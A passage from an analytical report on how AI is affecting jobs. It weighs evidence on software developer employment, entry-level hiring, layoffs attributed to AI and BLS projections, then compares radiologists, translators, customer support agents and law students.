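| Writing | Mostly substituted among heavy agent users, sped up for others | Baumann and colleagues: agents wrote 55% of committed lines | 2026 |
| Testing | Sped up | Felder and colleagues: 25% used AI for it several times a week; Demirer and colleagues: autonomous agents run tests on their own code | 2025 |
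| Reviewing | Little changed, with more to review | Felder and colleagues: interviewees spent more time checking AI's code | 2025 |
| Debugging | Sped up | Felder and colleagues: 36% used AI for it several times a week; Baumann and colleagues: 12% of requests | 2025 and 2026 |
| Deploying | Little changed | Demirer and colleagues: releases rose far less than commits, and autonomous agents could not release software themselves | 2025 |
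| Operating | Little changed, by assumption | Bhati proposes uses for agents but does not measure them | 2026 |

Writing code is the only task for which there is good evidence of substitution. The ratings for testing and reviewing could already be out of date, because most of the evidence comes from before the stronger models of late 2025. The lack of data on operating software is unfortunate because that task is the closest of the seven to what systems administrators did, and many of those who moved into DevOps now do it.

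### Why the share of code AI writes does not measure labour replaced

Companies often announce what share of their code AI writes. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, Google's share was 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers still had to approve the code. Respondents to a Sonar survey put the share at 42% in 2025, but this figure measures something different because it also included code that AI had "significantly assisted".

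The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google's AI laboratory, calls AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. His claim is about the pace of progress, and AI could speed up a project a great deal while people still did as much work as before.

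A company's share of AI-written code can be very high even if AI has replaced no human writing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a developer who uses all three kinds of tool changes about 17 times as many lines as before. If the developer still wrote as many lines by hand, AI would account for 94% of the total. Agents also tend to write longer code than necessary, which raises their share without making the software do more.

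Where AI replaces human coding, the time it saves depends on how long the coding used to take. If a developer spent a third of the week writing code and AI now writes 75% of it, that frees at most a quarter of the week. Some of the saved time then goes to instructing the agent and checking its code.

The share of code that AI writes can also understate how much it contributes. In a quarter of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent wrote none of the code, but it may have saved the developer hours of reading or searching for a fault.

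Executives may nevertheless be tempted to use the figure to explain job cuts. When Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026, its chief executive cited AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and that the cuts did not fall mainly on programmers and others whose work AI could do.

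*Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now says the percentage of code written by AI is no longer relevant at Google, which tracks productivity and quality instead. To measure the labour that AI replaces, a company would need to compare the hours people spend on each product, including its maintenance, before and after adopting the tools. It would also need to count the new products it built only because they had become cheaper to build.

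## Employment, hiring and layoffs since 2022

Employment records, unlike the share of code that AI writes, show how many people employers still pay to do a job. Two analyses of US records, both from March 2026, seem to conflict. Bessen found a record 2.5 million software developers employed in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, found that employment of "coders" had grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it.

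### Record employment and slower growth

Both findings can be true because coder employment kept growing, but more slowly. It grew by about 4.9% a year in the years before ChatGPT. The growth rate then fell by 3.9 percentage points, to about 1%, with no adjustment for other causes. At the new rate, 100 coders became 103 after three years, which is a record but 12 fewer than the 115 expected at the old rate.

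The two analyses also cover different occupations. Crane and Soto count every occupation that needs a good deal of programming, according to O*NET, a US government database of job requirements. Besides developers and programmers, their group includes systems administrators, database administrators, web developers and some scientists. The group held about 5.8 million jobs in November 2022, 37% of them developer jobs. Growing at 1% a year, it gained nearly 200,000 jobs by early 2026. Developers alone gained over 400,000, so the other coding occupations must have lost about 200,000. This estimate is rough because Crane and Soto rescale the survey figures and Bessen may not. Some of the loss is probably due to employers relabelling jobs, for example by calling their programmers developers.

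Bessen attributes record developer employment to growth in software output, which has risen by about 9.3% a year, faster than output per developer. If software output keeps growing at that rate, the number of developers would grow by about 5.2% a year with the pre-2022 productivity growth of 3.9%, and by about 3.1% a year with the 6.0% growth seen since. Faster productivity growth could therefore slow hiring, lowering annual employment growth by about two percentage points, while employment continued to set records.

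The 6.0% figure covers only three years, and Bessen calls it suggestive. Bessen also divides output by the number of developers, so a firm that stops hiring to save money, while its existing products keep selling, raises its measured productivity whether or not it uses AI.

### Why counts of developers range from 1.7 to 2.5 million

| Group | Jobs | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Coders, Crane and Soto | about 5.8 million | November 2022 |
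| Developers, Bessen | 2.5 million | February 2026 |
| Developers, BLS projections | 1,717,800 | 2025 |
| Developers, BLS employer survey | 1,687,890 | May 2025 |
| Programmers, BLS projections | 110,800 | 2025 |
| Programmers, BLS employer survey | 92,230 | May 2025 |

BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives 1.7 million developers for 2025, about 800,000 fewer than Bessen. The BLS figures come mainly from its survey of employers, while Bessen's total almost certainly comes from the monthly survey of households. Crane and Soto use the household survey, and their figures imply about 2.2 million developers in 2022, close to Bessen's starting point. Self-employment explains little of the gap, because the BLS projections include self-employed workers and are only 30,000 higher than the employer survey. Adding software testers raises the BLS total only to 1.9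 million.

Most of the difference must therefore come from how the surveys classify people. In the household survey, people describe their job and duties, and analysts choose a matching occupation. Crane and Soto looked at a public sample of such descriptions from a related survey and found that some people classed as developers said they worked in sales, answered customers' payroll questions or dealt with congressional affairs. Employers classify workers from their own records and seem to apply the developer category more narrowly. The household survey also finds far more programmers. It counted about 455,000 in 2022, whereas the employer survey had already counted fewer than 200,000 in 2019.

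Lemire (2026) notes in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay rose slightly. Programmer employment, by contrast, kept falling, as it had for two decades.

### How Crane and Soto separated coders from their industries

A slump in the industries that employ coders would slow the growth of coder employment even if AI had no effect. To allow for this, Crane and Soto estimated a counterfactual number of coders, assuming that coders had kept their share of the jobs in each industry.

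They began with the number of coders in each industry in each month, and rescaled the household figures to match total employment on employers' payrolls, because the household survey had missed some of the growth since the pandemic. They then measured how fast the rest of each industry's staff grew, leaving coders out. The counterfactual growth of coder employment is the average of these rates, weighted by where coders work:

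z = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is the share of all coders who work in an industry, and g is the growth in the number of other staff in that industry. Suppose 60% of coders work in software firms, where the number of other staff grows by 5%, and 40% work in banks, where it does not grow. The counterfactual growth in coder employment is then 3%. If coder employment grows by only 1%, the shortfall of two percentage points is specific to coders. Crane and Soto chained the monthly counterfactual growth rates into a series and compared it with actual coder employment.

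Before ChatGPT, coders were falling behind the counterfactual by about 1% a year. Afterwards they fell behind by about 4.2% a year, or 3.2 points more. By this measure, trouble in coders' industries accounts for only 0.7 points of the total slowdown of 3.9. As a check, Crane and Soto repeated the calculation for the fifth of jobs with the least AI exposure and in most versions found no significant change. When they redefined who counts as a coder, making the group about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance.

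Employers' payroll figures also suggest that the 3.2 points may be too high. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the staff, total employment grew by 3.8% a year before the pandemic and shrank by 1% a year after ChatGPT's release. These industries employ nearly half of all coders, so the 4.8-point fall in their growth could explain up to about two points of the slowdown. The real contribution is smaller, because part of the fall is the slowdown in coders' own employment, but it could still be well above 0.7 points.

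A shortfall of 3% a year for three years comes to about 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs. Many people who would have become coders found other work, and some may write code in jobs with other titles. Firms may also have held back on hiring because they expected AI to replace workers soon, even though it had not yet saved them any labour.

The counterfactual can also make a benefit of AI look like a loss. Crane and Soto tested their method on bank tellers, whose numbers stayed roughly flat from about 1980 as cash machines spread. The method shows a large loss for tellers because other bank jobs grew and tellers became a smaller share of the staff. But cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which helped banks open more of them and employ tellers there. If AI makes software cheaper and software firms expand, the counterfactual will rise too.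 Coder employment could then fall short of it even while AI was adding coding jobs.

### Young workers in payroll records

Employment totals for an occupation hide differences by age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of over 26 million US workers. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed by September 2025. The estimate compares jobs within the same firm, so a bad year at a particular employer doesn't explain the fall. Employment of experienced workers in the most exposed occupations held steady.

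Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to June 2026 and adopted a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The increase from the earlier estimate of 16% partly reflects the new measure, but the gap also widened under the new measure alone, from 15% in July 2025.

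Employment growth varied with how people used AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this classification to separate occupations where AI mainly substitutes for labour from those where it mainly complements labour. An increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth among the youngest workers, and the effect shrank with age. The same increase in complementary use had no clear effect on the young and was associated with about 2% higher growth among people in their forties.

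Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces book knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, and new graduates have mostly book knowledge. Consistent with this, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on practical knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on book knowledge, but this pattern is no longer statistically significant after allowing for how many graduates each occupation employs.

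Most of the young workers who held exposed jobs in 2022 did not lose them to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap between exposed and unexposed occupations came from reduced hiring, while the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both. By June 2026, nearly everyone who had been 22 to 25 in November 2022 was too old for that age group, so the missing workers are mainly people whom employers never hired. Dial telephones, by contrast, hurt existing operators more than the women who came after them. AI may also have led to some layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and others that suggests higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California.

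Base salaries have hardly changed, and they followed similar paths in exposed and unexposed jobs. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a great deal in software. In Autor and Thompson's model, flat pay could mean that AI is removing both easy and expert tasks. Salaries may also be slow to adjust.

### What else could explain the slowdown

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, making it more expensive for firms to invest in growth. But occupations with high AI exposure tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, while construction, for example, has low exposure and is more sensitive. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this sensitivity, the fall in employment for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, stayed at 18%. They concede that their measure of sensitivity comes from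 before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. A stronger argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

Technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. Pallás (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that software job postings peaked before ChatGPT was released. Employment in the US software industry grew by about 9% a year before the pandemic and 10% a year during it, then stopped growing. Crane and Soto found that by mid-2025, employment in coder-heavy industries was almost exactly where pre-pandemic growth would have put it, which fits a return to normal after over-hiring. A statistical test also detects a break in the coder series in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, although the gap with the counterfactual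 widened substantially only in mid-2024.

Over-hiring explains only part of the fall in employment among young workers. Their employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed in the first months of the pandemic, then fell by about 30. A simple correction for over-hiring would account for the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17, which took relative employment below where it started.

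A change in tax law affected software firms at about the same time. From 2022, US firms had to deduct the cost of research over several years instead of all at once, and developers' salaries usually count as research. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on developers could now owe tax despite making no profit, because it could deduct only part of the salaries in the first year. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the rule reduced research spending and another that found no reduction within firms. Coder employment also slowed in industries with few coders, where the rule should matter less. The gap among young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and all computer occupations, so the tax change can't be its main cause.

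Offshoring is harder to rule out for coders. If a bank moves its programming abroad and keeps its other US staff, coders become a smaller share of the bank's US workforce. Crane and Soto's method would record that as a loss specific to coders, just as it would if AI had done the work. They suspect that offshoring caused some of the decline in data entry, one of their historical examples. Offshoring is a weaker explanation for young workers in general, because the gap also appears in jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist.

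Remote work might make employers less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler, who used data from online professional profiles and job postings, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records as closely as they could, and the link remained. They think the different data explain the disagreement.

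Another possibility is that employers cut back on all hiring, and young people in exposed jobs were the most vulnerable. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. A shop can keep its 22-year-old staff by holding on to people it hired at 18, but a software firm has to recruit new ones. A general hiring freeze would therefore shrink the youngest group faster at the software firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap appears in jobs that don't need a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

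Allowing for education weakens the result more than any of these. Including the share of graduates in each occupation halved the fall for the most exposed jobs from 18% to 9%. Adding interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8%, which is no longer statistically significant. It is unclear how to interpret this. Part of the fall may be unrelated to AI, because graduates who missed schooling in the pandemic may be less prepared. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect.

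Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in the national American Community Survey (2.2%, with a confidence interval that includes zero) than in the ADP records (13.2%). ADP's clients tend to be large firms, and new small firms may have hired some of the young people whom large ones turned away. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in the survey. The survey figures end in 2024, so they can't be used to check the widening since then.

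Several other studies find little effect on overall employment. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which Crane and Soto cite, found that AI had little effect on wages or employment in Denmark. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also finds no broad job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all jobs. The Danish study came out before the more capable coding agents of late 2025, so it does not cover their effects.

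Employment of young workers fell most where people use AI to automate tasks, not where they use it for help. None of the rival explanations predicts this pattern, so AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring. The size of the reduction is much less certain, because the national survey points to a small effect and the payroll records point to a large one.

### Fewer exposed jobs and redesigned jobs

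Employers can respond to AI by advertising fewer of the jobs that it can partly do, or by changing what those jobs involve. Only the second would let people in an occupation move up a layer of abstraction without changing jobs. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, separated these two responses using 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They had a language model list the tasks in each advertisement and judge whether AI could substantially reduce the time each one takes without lowering its quality. Each advertisement's exposure score was the share of its tasks that met this test, so a developer job could become less exposed if the employer rewrote the description.

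To illustrate the calculation, suppose half of all advertisements are for coding jobs with a score of 0.6 and half are for nursing jobs with a score of 0.2, so the average is 0.4. Later, coding jobs make up only 40% of advertisements and their score falls to 0.5, which lowers the average to 0.32. The change in the mix of jobs alone would have lowered the average by 0.04, and the change in the coding score alone would have lowered it by 0.05. These add up to 0.09, which is 0.01 more than the actual fall of 0.08. The difference is an interaction, which arises because the redesigned coding jobs now make up a smaller share of advertisements.

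In the real data, average exposure fell during 2023 and partly recovered later. Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline from the third quarter of 2023 onwards to employers advertising fewer exposed jobs and 39.5% to redesign within jobs, with the interaction between the two making up the rest. Redesign became more important over time. Among senior jobs, about 71% of the change came from shifts in which jobs employers advertised. Among junior jobs, it came from a broader combination of fewer exposed vacancies and new task lists.

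The redesign figure gives some support to the idea that work moves up, since employers kept hiring for the same kinds of jobs but asked for more of what AI can't do. It is also harder to explain by interest rates or over-hiring, which would affect how many developers a firm wants but not what it asks them to do. Those causes could more easily explain the 52%, because a slump in technology hiring would also reduce the share of exposed jobs. However, an advertisement only describes the job an employer hopes to fill. The person hired may do quite different tasks, and may never have done the old version of the job.

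Software vacancies have since begun to recover. According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), US software listings rose by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers fell by 20%. DoNews' *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026), an automated news summary, dates the rise from February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, and cites figures from the jobs site Indeed in which senior roles made up 71% of the growth in the year to May 2026. But Crane and Soto note that developer openings on Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023 and then stayed mostly flat, so a 15% rise would still leave them more than 40% below their peak.

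### Companies that blamed AI for layoffs

If AI were replacing existing developers, some evidence should appear in layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three cases from 2026 that the press had linked to AI. In one, the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible and pointed to the better models of late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who left Block despite being offered a 75% raise to stay, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone with "very limited gains in productivity".

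Snap also blamed AI for its layoffs in April, but it was under pressure from an activist investor and had lost money every full year since it went public in 2017. It cut 150 jobs of various kinds in its augmented-reality division alone.

Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and news reports connected the two. Its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management and too many coordination jobs.

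Given these details, AI is unlikely to have been the main cause of the layoffs at Block and Snap, but it may have contributed. A company that must save money may cut more jobs if it expects AI to do the work of the staff it lays off. One employee's account, however credible, also isn't enough to show how AI affected a company of thousands.

Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs and hiring freezes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained such decisions, because it was received better than citing financial trouble. They also cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives worldwide, in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

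Narayanan and Kapoor take the tenfold difference as a sign that executives have accepted a misleading story about AI. They may be right, but people still lost their jobs in the anticipatory cuts. If firms don't get the savings they expected, they may have to hire again, though not necessarily the same people.

Two ways of counting layoffs attributed to AI give very different totals. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that, by the firm's count, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. New York requires employers to notify the state before large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI was a reason. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year ticked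 it. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, for 46 workers, or about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 affected across all the notices.

The two counts differ by a factor of about 100, and neither measures how many workers AI replaced. Announcing an AI reorganisation may please investors, and the announced cuts can be years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ticking a box on New York's official form brings no such benefit and could prompt awkward questions from staff and regulators, so the state's figure is probably too low.

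The announcements have recently spread beyond software. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that companies attributed 28% of November's job cuts to AI, and that these companies now included consumer-goods makers and insurers. According to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, technology firms have announced 178,450 cuts this year, 16% more than in the same period of 2025, even though cuts across all industries fell by 41%. The technology figures include everyone these firms plan to dismiss, including sales and support staff, so they can't show what happened to developers.

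### Why slower hiring leaves no trace in layoffs

Even a complete record of layoffs would miss most of the change that the payroll data suggest. Suppose a firm has 100 developers, 15 of whom leave each year for other jobs or retirement, and it normally hires 15 to replace them. If it hires only five, it has 90 developers a year later without dismissing anyone, filing a redundancy notice or announcing cuts. The ten people it would otherwise have hired don't know they missed out on a job there, and they appear in the statistics, if at all, as graduates who are still looking for work or who took a different job.

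Firms have good reasons to shrink without layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing staff have the unwritten knowledge needed to use AI well, and that dismissing them means paying severance, damaging morale and risking having to hire again. They conclude that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect. If so, the lack of AI layoffs in New York is poor evidence that AI has had little effect on jobs.

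The evidence also doesn't show that existing workers are safe. So far it fits the early steps in Axios' account of Amodei's forecast, in which employers stop hiring before they replace the people they have. It would look the same if employers intended to stop hiring but not to replace existing workers.

### The lower projection for developers

BLS now projects that developer employment will grow 10% between 2025 and 2035, down from about 18% for 2023 to 2033 but still more than three times the 3% it projects for all occupations. It expects the demand to come from AI, connected devices and security software. The projected growth is about 1% a year, compared with almost 5% a year between 2019 and 2025 for developers and testers in its employer survey.

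AI probably accounts for some of the reduction. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists computing among the fields where the agency has concentrated its AI-related changes, though it makes them cautiously. Slower hiring since 2022, whatever its cause, would also lower a projection that extends past trends.

For people trying to enter the occupation, growth matters less than whether employers refill the jobs that others leave. BLS projects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers together. About 18,500 of those come from growth, and the other 87,600 come from people retiring or changing occupation. If employers left one in five of those vacated jobs unfilled, they would cancel nearly all of the projected growth without laying anyone off.

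## Radiology, translation, customer support and law

Software is an unusual trade for studying automation because nobody needs a licence to write a program and customers seem to want much more software whenever it gets cheaper. Radiologists, translators, customer support workers and lawyers also do a lot of work that AI can do, but they differ from developers, and from each other, in who is responsible for mistakes and in how much more of their work people would buy at a lower price.

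### Radiologists after the 2016 prediction

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because within ten years AI would interpret scans better than they could. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has since grown by about 10%. In May, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

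The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, thinks Hinton's prediction was extraordinarily poor on its face, but he separates it from the advice that came with it. The prediction was partly right about the technology. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* notes that a free model released in 2017 could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. But models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital, according to Slashdot's summary of the article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. Hinton has since said the remark was only about image analysis. The advice was bad either way, because a doctor who ignored it and began the five or six years of specialist training in 2016 would have finished in the early 2020s and entered a profession that is now short of staff.

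Radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, monitor patients, teach and in some cases perform procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argues that if AI takes over one or two tasks, doctors will spend more time on the others. The occupation would then survive, but it might employ fewer people. If AI did all the interpreting, each radiologist could handle about 56% more cases (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56), so the work would have to grow by the same amount to keep everyone employed. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

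Radiologists may not all move into the remaining tasks, either. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that the share of radiologists who did no work related to image-guided procedures rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023. AI probably had little to do with this, since most of the period came before hospitals used it much. But the trend suggests that radiologists with more free time won't automatically spend it on procedures.

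So far, AI has saved radiologists little time. Only about half of US radiologists use it. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are false. Other tools help with paperwork. Rad AI, a company founded by a former radiologist, says its software saves nearly an hour a shift by drafting the conclusions of reports.

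Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and it is unclear who would be liable if an AI working alone missed a tumour. Under this payment rule, a tool that makes scans cheaper to produce creates more work for radiologists, because a doctor must read each extra scan. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have also raised demand for scans. The technologists who take the images are in short supply too. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the shortage at 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area alone.

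Some people doubt the rule is still necessary. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this, though a company that sells to radiologists wrote the article. We can't use the current shortage of radiologists to decide who is right, because the rule is still in force. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a BLS projection that radiologist employment will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034. Training places in diagnostic radiology also rose 4% in 2025, to 1,208.

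### Translators who correct machine drafts

Translators have competed with good free software for much longer than radiologists have. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the US after Google Translate became an app in 2010, and found lower translator employment where more people used it. Instrumental-variable estimation, which DeStefano and colleagues also used to study cloud adoption, supported the result.

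The number of interpreter and translator jobs is still falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted about 78,300 in 2023, according to Slator, and 75,300 in 2024, according to Maryland ODHH, a state office for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. BLS's *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 for 2025. The self-employed share fell from 32% to 28% between 2023 and 2025, which means about 4,400 fewer freelancers, equal to the entire decline in jobs.

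BLS counts interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, together with translators, who work with text. Hospitals, schools and courts need interpreters on the spot, so the missing freelancers were probably mostly translators. The official median pay of $60,170 excludes the self-employed, who seem to have lost the most work.

Many translators now do post-editing, which means correcting a draft produced by software. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* found that post-editing costs customers about 40% less than ordinary translation, and that they had more documents translated as a result. Translators earned less per word but translated more words per hour. If their rates also fell by 40%, they would need to work 67% faster to earn as much per hour, and customers would have to order 67% more words to keep them working the same hours, which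 requires a price elasticity of 1. AI Directory, summarising a *Financial Times* report, mentions a translator of legal and academic texts whose rate per word fell by about half, and who would therefore have to work twice as fast to earn as much per hour.

Post-editing seems closer to doing the same job at a lower piece rate than to moving up a layer of abstraction. Translators now check work instead of producing it, but they still have to read every sentence in two languages, and some find this more tiring than translating. A programmer who moved from machine code to FORTRAN could stop reading machine code. Post-editors also don't usually gain any say over what the client translates or for whom. Localisers have a better claim to have moved up, because they adapt a whole product for another country, which includes deciding what to change as well as how to say it.

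Specialised work has lasted better, because a mistranslated contract or dosage can be very expensive and clients will pay a person to prevent it. Outside the courts, though, translators generally need no certificate, and a client who is happy with the machine's draft can use it. BLS projects 2% growth by 2035, or 1,500 jobs. Much of the demand it describes is for interpreters, including sign-language interpreters for video calls. Beginners usually need a degree and often gain experience through freelance or volunteer assignments. Small, low-risk assignments like these are probably the easiest to leave to software.

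### Customer support, where beginners gained most

*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, was one of the first large field studies of generative AI. It followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave them an assistant, based on an early GPT model, that suggested replies during text chats with customers. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

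Customer support agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled and least experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best became only slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The software had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so new agents were in effect picking up the habits of good ones.

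This early result, which many people took as good news for beginners, came from a tool that advised human agents. Even with such a tool, a company with a fixed number of customer problems needs 13% fewer agents if each agent solves 15% more. Current systems also talk to customers directly. In September 2025, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said the company had cut 4,000 support jobs and that the remaining 5,000 workers shared their roles with AI agents (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*).

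The national figures are also poor. Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while total US employment rose by 0.8%. BLS has projected a decline of about 5% over a decade in each of these three rounds:

| Projection round | Jobs at the start | Projected jobs ten years later |
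|---|---|---|
| 2022–32 | 2,982,900 | 2,820,200 |
| 2024–34 | 2,814,000 | 2,660,300 |
| 2025–35 | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 |

The first and third rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Customer Service Representatives* and *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The second comes from a careers page, also titled *Customer Service Representatives*, that repeats BLS data. The job loss that BLS expected over the ten years from 2022 happened in two years, and nearly all of the loss it expected from 2024 happened in one. The comparison is rough because BLS revises its starting figures between rounds of projections, but the employer survey shows a similar fall for the last year. The newest projection may well be too optimistic.

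The job losses have other possible causes besides AI. Rogelberg reports that employment in overseas call centres is still rising quickly, so some of the US jobs may have moved abroad. In February the research firm Gartner (2026) attributed most of the recent cuts at least partly to the wider economy. It also predicted that half the companies that blamed AI for staff cuts would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles.

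There is some evidence of workers moving up. A later survey by Gartner (2026) found that 63% of service managers were gradually shrinking their front-line staff by not replacing people who left, and were giving those who stayed more valuable work. The survey also found that 31% had made or were planning layoffs because of AI by early 2027, and the two groups may overlap. Employers can easily cut staff through attrition in this occupation because so many people leave it. BLS projected 341,700 openings a year even though it expected the number of jobs to fall. But the workers who stay and move into better work are a selected group, and "more valuable work" is the managers' description.

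Beginners have the most to lose from this kind of attrition. The job requires only a high school diploma and short training, so it has long been a way into office work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that young people's employment fell in clerical work, especially customer service, but not in the technical jobs where AI had advanced the most. This suggests that employers have hired fewer beginners since the field study, in which beginners gained the most from the assistant.

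### Lawyers and consultants

Law has the best series of trials outside software. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks and graded everyone's work without knowing who had used it. Those with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most.

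Newer models also improved the quality of the work. In a trial with 127 students, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a tool built for lawyers. LawNext (2025) reports that both raised quality on four of six assignments and saved time on nearly all of them. Midwest Frontier AI describes a third trial, from April 2026, in which Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 Minnesota law students four tasks, including a memo that drew together the law from a package of materials. AI raised overall performance by nearly 60% without harming the students' reasoning, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

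Shen and Tamkin found the opposite among programmers, who learned less about a new library when AI helped them. Schwarcz attributes the law result to AI giving students a better grasp of the legal framework. The results may differ because a clear AI-written summary of the law teaches the reader some law, whereas a programmer can finish a working program with AI without understanding it. The law trial was also too short to show how five years of working this way would affect a young lawyer.

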